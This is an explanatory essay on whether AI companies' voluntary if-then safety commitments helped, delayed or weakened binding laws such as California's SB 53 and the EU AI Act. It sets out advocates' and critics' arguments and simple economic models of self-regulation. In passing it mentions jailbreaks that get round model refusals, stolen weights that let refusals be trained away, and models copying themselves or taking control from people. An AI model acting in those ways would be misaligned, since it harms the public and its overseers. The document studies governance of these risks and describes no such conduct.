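# Did voluntary if-then commitments advance or forestall binding AI regulation?

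## If-then commitments and the laws in dispute

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to have stated safeguards in place if one of its models gains a stated dangerous capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer promises to delay deploying the model or developing it further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first document containing such promises in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The general term for these documents is frontier safety framework, but companies use their own names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at Anthropic and Preparedness Framework at OpenAI.

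No law required the promises when the companies made them. Some of their designers hoped governments would later enact the parts that worked, while critics feared governments would see the promises and decide they didn't need to act. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules for developers of the most capable models, and people still disagree about whether the promises helped bring about those rules, delayed them or weakened them.

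### A worked example

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He had worked on the idea with the AI evaluation group METR in 2023. He explained the commitments through one extended example, an AI model that can guide a novice in making a weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make one.

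The commitment first sets a tripwire capability, the level of ability that triggers the "then" part. In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the tripwire when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. A model that can only answer textbook questions about pathogens is well below this level, and its developer has to do little beyond further testing.

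Once a model has the capability, the developer needs two safeguards. The first must reliably prevent even a determined user of the deployed model from getting the dangerous advice. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. The commitment therefore specifies a result and lets the developer choose the method. A developer might combine refusal training with monitoring of users' requests, then hire a "red team" to attack the system and accept the safeguard only if the attackers fail.

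The other safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away, so a theft would undo the deployment safeguard. The developer must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

If the developer cannot manage both, it must not deploy or even store the model. Karnofsky expects this to mean, in practice, pausing development at the first warning signs, before building a model that nobody can safely store.

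An if-then commitment depends heavily on knowing how close a model is to the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model and count how many produced a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be near it, so a careful commitment triggers the safeguards early to leave a buffer. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, such as having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A legislature that put the tripwire in a statute would face the same measurement problem.

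The appeal of if-then commitments is partly political, because people who think the capability is imminent can expect safeguards soon, while people who think it will never come can expect to pay for little more than tests. One weakness is that the Carnegie Endowment primer allows early voluntary commitments to include an escape clause, which frees a developer if a rival without such commitments comes close to building more capable models.

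### Who made the commitments

In the first large round of AI safety pledges, companies promised practices such as testing their models for dangers and protecting unreleased weights, but they named no capability at which they would stop, so these were not if-then commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that 15 leading US companies made these voluntary commitments to the administration in 2023 and that Apple joined them in July 2024. When Anthropic (2023) published its RSP, it said that a promise to withhold a model if expert attackers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse goes further than a promise to let them look for one.

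The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. Stricter security and deployment rules apply at the third level, which a model reaches if, among other things, it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to a British government initiative on the subject, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

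OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it. Google DeepMind announced a looser framework the following May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). This framework listed critical capability levels but let the company choose the safeguards for each level case by case, and it allowed "additional protocols" instead of putting development on hold.

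Four days later, on 21 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced the commitments jointly with South Korea in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approaches later if they explained the changes publicly.

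By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the original 16 signers, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. The other six original signers had not fully met the pledge, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

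Not every published framework contains an if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had none of the three.

### What counts as binding

In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described most risk management initiatives as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements. Such requirements can differ greatly in strength, as three invented clauses show when applied to a company whose only check for weapons risk is a ten-question biology quiz.

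A **disclosure duty** requires a developer to publish its framework. For example, a clause might read, "A developer shall publish its method for deciding whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon." A company whose method is a quiz complies by describing the quiz. The law doesn't require a better check, but outsiders can now see how poor this one is and may shame the company into improving it.

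A **duty to comply** obliges a developer to follow the framework it wrote: "A developer shall follow its published method and shall pay a fine for each departure from it." The company must give every model the quiz and act on the score as it said it would. But the company still chooses the quiz, and it can switch to an easier one unless the law restricts revisions. Vague drafting weakens the duty further, because a regulator would struggle to fine a company that promised only to consider an action. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve published frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development.

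A **prescribed safeguard** is a standard that the law sets, such as "No developer shall release a model that passes the Agency's weapons test until a licensed auditor confirms that users cannot obtain the dangerous advice." The quiz no longer matters, because the company has lost the power to decide what is dangerous and what is safe enough.

All of these clauses are legally binding, and much of the dispute depends on which of them a speaker means. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which combines a disclosure duty with a duty to comply. People who think voluntary commitments lead to binding regulation can cite it as proof. But those who reserve the term "binding regulation" for prescribed safeguards will see the companies' own promises with a fine attached, and can cite *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis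 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Karnofsky wrote in his primer that governments should ultimately regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves, and a duty to comply with a self-written framework does not meet that standard.

Politicians have used "binding" even more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump called a one-page safety accord with six AI companies "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary and imposes none of the three duties. That month Congress was still considering how to codify guardrails on frontier AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

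### Three claims about cause

The stepping-stone claim is that voluntary commitments made binding law more likely or better. The substitution claim is that they made binding law seem unnecessary, and so made it less likely or later. The anchoring claim is that they led to law but limited its content to what companies already did.

Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to the AI company xAI, made the stepping-stone claim when the Seoul commitments came out, saying in the UK government's press release that they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

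Each claim compares what happened with what would have happened if the companies had promised nothing, which nobody can observe. The sequence of events is a poor substitute for that comparison. President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in October of that year, a few months after companies began giving him their pledges. His administration later said that the order "built on" the pledges, which suggests they helped lead to it. But Karnofsky notes that interest in AI's risks had surged after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. That surge could have produced both the pledges and the order. Without the pledges, the order might have come anyway, and it might have come sooner or been stricter.

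Laws can also influence voluntary commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five leading developers had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with both Californian and European law in mind, draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies that METR introduced in 2023. An idea can therefore be traced from a voluntary proposal to a legal compliance document, which is good evidence of where the content came from but weak evidence of whether a law would have passed without the proposal.

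The substitution claim and the anchoring claim could also both be right, since pledges could have delayed a law by two years and then supplied its text. Evidence about timing therefore has to be kept separate from evidence about content. The most useful evidence on timing would come from lawmakers' stated reasons for acting or declining to act, from governments that accepted pledges while bills were pending, and from experiments that show a company's promise to some people but not others.

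### Main pledges, bills and laws, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** The White House announces voluntary safety pledges from seven AI companies; eight more join in September.
- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- **7 February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
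- **17 May 2024:** Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **1 August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** The Paris summit opens, the deadline for the Seoul signers' frameworks.
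- **10 July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its RSP, by the dates in METR's *Published company policies*.
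- **June 2026:** President Trump signs an executive order on AI innovation and security.
- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

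## The case for commitments as a step toward law, and the charge of safety-washing

Most of the early argument over whether if-then commitments would help or hinder binding regulation took place in October 2023, within weeks of Anthropic publishing its RSP. No company yet had a record of keeping or breaking such a commitment, so both sides were making predictions.

Several of the advocates had ties to the companies. Karnofsky has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its RSP. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had helped draft the policy he was defending. METR, then known as ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on it. Insiders like these know best which safeguards are practical, but their companies stood to gain if lawmakers settled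 for rules the companies already followed.

### Karnofsky's route from promise to law

Karnofsky gave the fullest version of the argument in his Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024. Because so little was known, he thought many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A legislature that wrote them into law might force everyone to follow the wrong ones.

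Voluntary commitments let companies try out safety tests and security measures before the law requires them. One developer might quiz its model on biology while another watches novices attempt harmless laboratory work with its model's help, and each would learn what its method costs and what it misses. Karnofsky thought this kind of experimentation, including outsiders' criticism of the published policies, might be the fastest way to gather such knowledge.

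Outsiders then need a way to check the practices that work. Karnofsky suggested that, starting in one to two years, there could be more emphasis on formal industry standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and on third-party audits of whether companies were keeping their commitments.

Law comes last, once practices are mature enough for formal standards. Policymakers can then base rules on the commitments that have proved practical. Karnofsky could imagine practices maturing this far in about two years, which would put the earliest such law around autumn 2026, though he offered this timeline as an example. California's SB 53 came a year earlier, but lawmakers could impose its duty to comply without knowing which safeguards work.

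Karnofsky thought it was probably too early to make companies adhere to specific if-then commitments, and he advised governments to encourage commitments in the meantime. Legislators could ask companies in hearings and letters where their tripwires were, and regulators could give companies incentives to write commitments. Government AI safety institutes could publish nonbinding guidance more ambitious than anything companies had volunteered.

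This advice makes the stepping-stone claim hard to test while governments wait, because a government that follows the advice will act the same way as one that has accepted pledges in place of law. Both will hold hearings, praise the frameworks and set no binding requirements.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also expected any given capability to get cheaper, so that more developers would have it and fewer of them would follow the same practices. He therefore thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination, with stricter rules than developers would write for themselves. He warned that if-then commitments might not be ready in time if AI became extremely dangerous within a few years, which is a risk for any plan that needs two years of practice before legislation.

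Karnofsky wrote that policymakers would be "in a position to create regulations" once practices had matured. Because lawmakers would then know what works, any laws they passed would probably be better, but this is not much of a reason to expect them to pass any.

He had addressed political will a year earlier, in October 2023. If there was strong support for rules well beyond what companies wanted, he expected politicians to treat the companies' practices as a minimum. Without that support, he thought industry standards that included a conditional pause would still be a major improvement on having none. By this reasoning, the commitments help in either case unless they weaken the demand for stricter rules, which critics said they would.

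### Where the early advocates differed

A year before Karnofsky's primer, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a similar sequence. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and stress-test the policies while the developers gained experience following them. Regulators could later draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had carried them out. METR did not think regulators should simply copy the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

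METR made its clearest statement about law only after readers complained. The original post, preserved as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, introduced RSPs as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, and as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. On 26 October 2023, METR rewrote the introduction to say that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". METR explained that some readers had worried it would seem to be saying the opposite. It also replaced the phrase "middle ground" with "broad appeal".

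Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of its proposal, addressed the same worry that month. He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because some developers would not adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. But he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, because they would show lawmakers what developers already did, build up procedures and experience that regulators would need, and make the idea that AI can require serious precautions more legitimate. He said he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

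Christiano said he was not an expert on policy, though people with more expertise seemed broadly to agree with this judgment. He had mostly seen RSPs proposed in settings where the likely alternative was less action. That is little evidence about how RSPs would affect a legislature already considering a strict bill, where the alternative to a voluntary commitment might be a law.

Christiano was also less patient than Karnofsky. He thought the risk was large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate at once, for example by requiring extra protective measures before developers trained models larger than existing ones. Karnofsky agreed that the world was not ready for very advanced AI. In October 2023 he wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation. But he did not expect everyone to come to share it, and he saw RSPs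 as a compromise that people with very different views could support.

*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) gave the most confident account of how voluntary commitments become law. In this scenario, AI companies commit to stop scaling up their models at certain capability levels and to resume only when they meet safety targets. Governments see that this works and base "hard regulation" on it. Later, when models might be capable of taking control from people, the law requires developers to stop unless they can show that they understand a model's inner workings. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well and did not say he expected it to happen by default.

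His account partly fills a gap in Karnofsky's by giving politicians a motive. He argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies have committed to safety standards and the rest are "charging ahead recklessly", because the solution is obvious. Companies that have already committed lose little from a law that also binds their rivals.

But a law passed to make the last 20 percent of companies comply would need only to bring them up to the level of the majority. Hubinger hoped governments would adopt stronger rules than the companies had, yet the same mechanism that makes his version of the stepping-stone claim plausible could also anchor the law to the companies' existing commitments.

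Hubinger also called voluntary commitments one of the most historically effective ways to shape regulation, but gave no example. One possible example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It inspected plants intensively and worked closely with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission was already regulating the industry when the institute began, so this is evidence that strict self-regulation can exist alongside law, not that it produces law.

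He had another reason for starting with promises. The strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. This makes the promises easy to obtain, but the company has to give up the profits later, when it has a valuable model and the strongest reason to revise its policy.

Hubinger's title does not distinguish voluntary RSPs from those imposed through regulation. One reviewer wrote at the start of 2025 that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", though RSPs imposed through regulation might be. The reviewer no longer saw a likely path to 80 percent of companies having reasonable policies before AI became very powerful, and doubted that durable regulation would enforce them even if companies adopted such policies. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step in his account.

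Anthropic's description of its RSP became more ambitious over the autumn of 2023. In September, Anthropic hoped the RSP would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". The chief executive's November speech, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, described RSPs not as a substitute for regulation "but rather a prototype for it". Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* again presented the RSP as a possible prototype and "crucially, not as an alternative to regulation".

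METR had said that it designed RSPs for companies rather than policymakers, which is a more modest description than "prototype". A company that writes the prototype of a law has in effect written its first draft, and whether that is good depends on how much lawmakers change it.

### The critics' argument

The most detailed criticism came from Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI standards at European and international bodies. He posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) on 25 October 2023.

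Campos began with how other dangerous industries manage risk. A company decides how much risk is acceptable, lists the ways its project could cause harm, and estimates how likely and severe each is. It changes the design until the risks are low enough, then keeps monitoring them and reports to the people exposed to them. A company that cannot show its risks are acceptable has failed, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

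Campos argued that RSPs don't define an acceptable level of risk. They name a worrying capability without giving the probability of a catastrophe once a model has it, or just before. Anthropic's policy, for example, called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could keep itself running in the real world by copying itself. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. For comparison, he noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years.

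Without such numbers, a policymaker would struggle to tell an ambitious policy from a weak one. Campos expected companies to push for weak policies, arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation. He expected policymakers to accept these policies because they seemed to offer safety without slowing AI down.

Defenders of RSPs usually answered that these were first versions and that companies would make them more ambitious. Campos asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years. He could think of aviation, but its standards had improved over decades and after many crashes. He concluded that RSPs would do harm by default.

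Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will fail because they understand how reactors work. Nobody understands AI models nearly as well, which weakens Campos's demand for numbers. He acknowledged this but said regulators had used such methods in the 1970s, when nuclear accidents were also poorly understood. He thought that if a developer knows too little to give even a rough estimate, that is a reason to worry about the model.

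Campos and other critics made three charges that need separate answers: that the policies mislead people about safety, that they displace law, and that they become the template for weak law.

### The charge that the policies mislead

Campos objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it implies, before anyone has run the tests, that a company will go on scaling and can do so responsibly. He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. He also objected to the escape clause that lets a developer keep scaling if its rivals are less careful. METR's version asked the developer to first try every other way of reducing the danger, and to tell its employees, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. Campos called this a "white knight clause" and said it destroyed the commitment, since every AI company believes it is one of the good ones.

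One critic who answered Christiano online called RSPs safety-washing and said they created a perception of safety instead of ensuring it. The critic noted that Anthropic had limited its policy to catastrophes that a model causes directly, so the company could keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees judged such a catastrophe improbable. Another critic feared that companies would care more about passing their tests than about whether their models were safe.

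The advocates conceded much of this. Christiano agreed that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name, and that it would be bad if the name gave a false sense of security. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold but still leave a lot of it, and he accepted that a company imposing a 1 percent risk of human extinction was not behaving responsibly. At least one critic thought even the tenfold estimate was dangerous, because policymakers would take it as a promise that the plan was enough.

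Christiano's main defense was that a published policy exposes a company to criticism. Outsiders can point out which test is too easy or which safeguard is missing, which they couldn't do if the company had only a vague intention to be careful. This has proved partly right, since Stelling and colleagues could document the frameworks' vague wording because the companies had published them. But only specialists read these documents closely, and a politician may know little about an RSP beyond its name.

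Campos wanted each policy to begin with a warning that it was a voluntary commitment made during a race, that nobody could show it was sufficient to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments should not adopt it as public policy. The warning would then refer readers to a separate document describing sufficient policies and recommend that regulation implement those instead.

METR rewrote its introduction the day after Campos published his post, crediting feedback from unnamed readers, so his post may or may not have been a cause. The new wording met about half of his request. It said plainly that voluntary commitments were not enough, but it still recommended RSPs as a testbed for future regulation, whereas Campos wanted them declared unfit for that use. Anthropic kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", while OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose framework names without the word "responsible".

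Campos also proposed a way to settle how much risk the policies allowed. An independent body would pick risk managers, AI experts and forecasters with no conflict of interest. They would publish their methods and estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that a hostile state would steal a model at Anthropic's third level. He had already asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew a similar question, and several put the yearly chance of human extinction from such a model above 1 percent. He did not say how many people he asked, so their answers are weak evidence about the risk, but they do suggest that some informed people did not consider the policy safe even if Anthropic followed it perfectly.

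The charge of safety-washing is about honesty, and it can be true whether commitments advance or delay binding regulation. A misleading promise may lead lawmakers to think they needn't act. But if a company publicly breaks that promise, lawmakers have a concrete reason to act that they wouldn't otherwise have had.

### The charge that the policies displace law

Critics gave two reasons for this substitution claim. Politicians might believe the promises were adequate, or they might doubt them but support them anyway because doing so would look like action. In late 2023 one critic thought the British government wanted something substantial to show voters, and that a weak commitment from the companies might satisfy it. People worried about AI would then have used a rare period of political attention to get a weak measure when they could have had a stronger one.

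Karnofsky, one of the advocates, acknowledged in October 2023 that governments might refrain from regulating because they thought RSPs were sufficient, or might simply write RSPs into law when they should do more. He judged the risk fairly low and worth taking. He thought people who consider a measure an improvement but not enough should accept it and argue for more, because opposing every improvement that others might mistake for a full solution would make it much harder to build coalitions.

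Hubinger disagreed with the critics, arguing that campaigners gain influence from early wins and do not have a fixed stock of it to save for the most important moment. He cited American presidents, who tend to find later bills easier to pass after getting earlier ones through Congress. An early success with RSPs, he argued, would likewise make stricter rules easier to win.

A president who passes a bill has shown that he can get Congress to act, so he is an imperfect comparison for a company that adopts a policy and shows that it will act without Congress. Adopting the policy might increase the company's influence more than that of the people who want a law. It could still help those people if they had pushed the company into making the promise and everyone knew it.

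Much of the disagreement was about timing. Advocates expected more opportunities to regulate as AI became more important to the economy, so a weak measure in 2023 need not prevent a strong one later. On that view, a two-year delay might be worth accepting to get rules that worked. Campos thought dangerous models would arrive before governments had time to revise their rules, in which case the same delay could do as much harm as never regulating.

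The if-then form offers a way around the delay. By 2024, opponents of legislation were calling for "evidence-based" policy and saying that nobody had yet shown that AI could cause a catastrophe. Transformer, an AI policy publication, pointed out that lawmakers could pass an if-then rule before the evidence arrived, because its restrictions would apply only if it did. If lawmakers waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took 24 months to legislate, they might be too late.

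Transformer favored a duty to comply over voluntary promises and commitments written by governments. It cited reports of rushed safety tests at OpenAI as a sign that companies under competitive pressure would ignore unenforced promises. But it argued that people knew too little to put particular tests into law.

Karnofsky and Transformer viewed the evidence similarly, and both thought it premature to prescribe specific commitments. Karnofsky concluded that governments should encourage companies to write their own, while Transformer concluded that governments should require companies to write and keep them. The uncertainty Karnofsky described is therefore a good argument against prescribing safeguards, but not against requiring companies to keep the commitments they write.

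### The charge that the policies become weak law

The third charge is that companies write a lenient framework, ask governments to enforce it, and gain the state's approval for what they were already doing. This is the anchoring claim made as a criticism, and it applies only if governments do legislate. The critic who accused RSPs of safety-washing called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Campos said he would welcome an extremely ambitious RSP as law but expected governments to adopt the misleading version.

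A more specific objection came from a critic who thought RSPs put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In most dangerous industries, a company must show that its product is safe before it may proceed. RSPs, as the critic read them, let a developer continue until somebody found evidence that its model was dangerous. The critic did not want regulators to build on that approach and thought governments might have been willing to start with something stricter.

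A defender of RSPs answered that a good policy does put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue before each risky step that the step is safe. While models are weak, "our tests show the model is too weak to do this" is a reasonable argument. The defender admitted it was unclear whether companies would make good arguments voluntarily, or whether a regulator would insist on them. The quality of the tests matters a great deal, because a developer can satisfy the burden of proof on paper with lax tests.

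It is also difficult for outsiders to check the tests. An auditor might be unable to confirm that the model it examined was the one the company released. A law that required the right tests but gave no one access to verify them would still leave most of the power with the developers.

METR replied that outsiders would probably demand higher standards, but it gave no mechanism for this. Karnofsky did give one, arguing that strong political support would turn company practice into a minimum for regulation. But he treated that support as independent of the promises. If the promises reassured people, support for strict rules would fall, and the law would require no more than the minimum. His answer to the charge that commitments lead to weak law therefore works only if the charge that they displace law is largely false.

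The companies' later positions complicate the charge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for rigorous testing and auditing of the most capable models. He wrote that if models did not meet high safety standards, their release "should be blocked or reversed". That would take the final decision away from the developer, which no RSP does. An executive who wanted the law to stop at existing practice would have no obvious reason to ask for this, though a public statement is a much weaker commitment than support for a particular bill.

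### What each claim predicts

If voluntary promises displace law, lawmakers should pass fewer laws or pass them later, while if the promises become weak law, lawmakers should pass laws that resemble them. Both charges can be right, but a critic who switches between them can explain any outcome by saying that the promises displaced a bill that failed or weakened one that passed.

Advocates of voluntary commitments, like their critics, can fit their view to either outcome. If a law passes, they can credit the commitments, and if none does, they can say the commitments were the best anyone could have got. Each side's claim is worth testing only if some possible outcome would count against it.

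Some evidence that looks decisive fits more than one claim. A law written in a company's vocabulary fits the stepping-stone claim and the anchoring claim equally well. The way to distinguish them is to check whether the law requires anything the leading companies were not already doing. A company's support for a bill is also hard to interpret without knowing what the bill contained and what the company had asked lawmakers to remove. Broken promises support the charge of safety-washing, but they don't show how the promises affected legislation.

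Lawmakers' stated reasons would best support the claim that pledges take the place of law if lawmakers cited pledges when rejecting a bill that otherwise had the votes. Those reasons would best support the claim that pledges lead to law if lawmakers cited the companies' experience when passing a law that required more than companies were already doing.

| Claim | Bills | Lobbying | Legal texts | Company conduct |
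|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stepping-stone** | Lawmakers cite company frameworks as proof that rules are workable, and act sooner where companies have made promises | Companies with frameworks support binding rules, partly to restrain rivals without them | Laws start from tested practice and go beyond it, with prescribed safeguards following within a few years | Companies follow their frameworks, publish what they learn and accept outside audits |
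| **Substitution** | Lawmakers cite pledges as a reason to wait, and bills stall or fail after companies make them | Companies point to their frameworks when they oppose bills | Few binding laws pass, or they pass later than in places without pledges | Companies make promises when legislation threatens and weaken them when the threat passes |
| **Anchoring** | Bills pass once lawmakers remove what goes beyond company practice | Companies oppose strict drafts and support those that match their frameworks | Laws impose disclosure duties and duties to comply with self-written frameworks, but few prescribed safeguards | Companies change little when the law takes effect, apart from adding compliance documents |
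| **Safety-washing** | Officials describe the promises as stronger than they are | Companies advertise the promise to pause and say little about the escape clause | No distinct prediction | Companies revise or ignore commitments when keeping them would be expensive |

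## Models and experiments on whether self-regulation weakens demand for law

Long before any AI company wrote a safety framework, economists asked whether firms can forestall a law by regulating themselves. Their models describe when a rational public would stop campaigning for a law, and later experiments studied how people react to companies' promises. Nearly all of this work concerns pollution, fishing, plastic waste and similar problems, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

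### How a voluntary measure can end a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled a polluting industry. The firms first decide how much pollution control to install voluntarily. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for more. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and how much extra control the government requires depends on what each side spends. The firms then make and sell their goods.

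Before people can lobby, they have to find out how the pollution affects them, learn which policies would work and agree on a strategy. Maxwell and colleagues call the burden of these steps "organizing costs". They set firms' organizing costs at zero, because a few companies can organize much more easily than a large number of consumers.

When firms clean up voluntarily, consumers gain whether or not they go on to campaign for a law. But they gain more if they don't campaign, because a law would now achieve less. Once a law would add less than the campaign costs, consumers won't campaign. Firms clean up no further than that point, since doing more would cost them money without benefiting them.

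Firms can forestall a law through voluntary measures only when consumers' organizing costs are neither very high nor very low. If the costs are very high, consumers would never campaign, so firms have no reason to adopt voluntary measures. If they are very low, firms would have to do almost as much as a law would require, and they may prefer to risk the outcome of the political process. Firms can forestall a law over a wider range of organizing costs if they coordinate their voluntary measures than if each acts alone.

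Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, reduced the idea to a short formula. Let *M* be the value of the law to the campaigners, *V* the value of the voluntary measures, *k* the cost of a campaign and *p* the chance that a bill passes once the campaign has begun. A campaign brings an average gain of *p*(*M* − *V*), so nobody campaigns if this is no more than *k*. The least that firms can do to prevent a campaign is therefore

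*V* = *M* − *k*/*p*.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. A law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it costs 30 and always succeeds. If companies do nothing, the public pays 30 to gain 100, so it campaigns.

Now the companies adopt voluntary measures worth 75. A law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign costs, so no one campaigns. The formula shows that measures worth 70 would have been enough.

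The measures might also make campaigning cheaper. If companies publish their safety tests and explain what their safeguards involve, campaigners no longer have to work out what a law could require. If this cuts the cost of the campaign to 20, the law still adds only 25, but that now exceeds the cost, so the campaign returns. Christiano expected company policies to help regulation in roughly this way, by giving lawmakers procedures and experience to draw on. Maxwell and colleagues treat organizing costs as fixed, so their model omits this effect.

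Finally, suppose the campaign costs 30 again, but the public expects companies to weaken or abandon the measures enough to lose half their value. The public then values the measures at 37.5, so a law would add 62.5 and the campaign goes on. With this much distrust, companies would have to promise measures worth 140 to stop the campaign, more than the law itself would achieve.

| Illustrative case | Value the public puts on the measures | What a law would add | Cost of a campaign | Does the public campaign? |
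|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies do nothing | 0 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Companies adopt measures worth 75 | 75 | 25 | 30 | No |
| The measures also make campaigning cheaper | 75 | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| The public expects to lose half their value | 37.5 | 62.5 | 30 | Yes |

Safety-washing could do harm under the same numbers. Suppose the public trusts the measures completely, but they turn out to be worth only 37.5. Nobody campaigns, so the public gets 37.5 instead of the 70 it would have got by campaigning, which is the value of the law minus the cost of getting it. Weak promises do this harm only when people trust them, because a promise that nobody believes does not reduce the demand for a law.

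Real bills often fail, which makes them easier to forestall. If a campaign has only a 50 percent chance of success, voluntary measures worth 40 are enough to stop it, because half of the remaining 60 only just covers the campaign's cost of 30. If the chance is below 30 percent, the public would not campaign even if companies did nothing.

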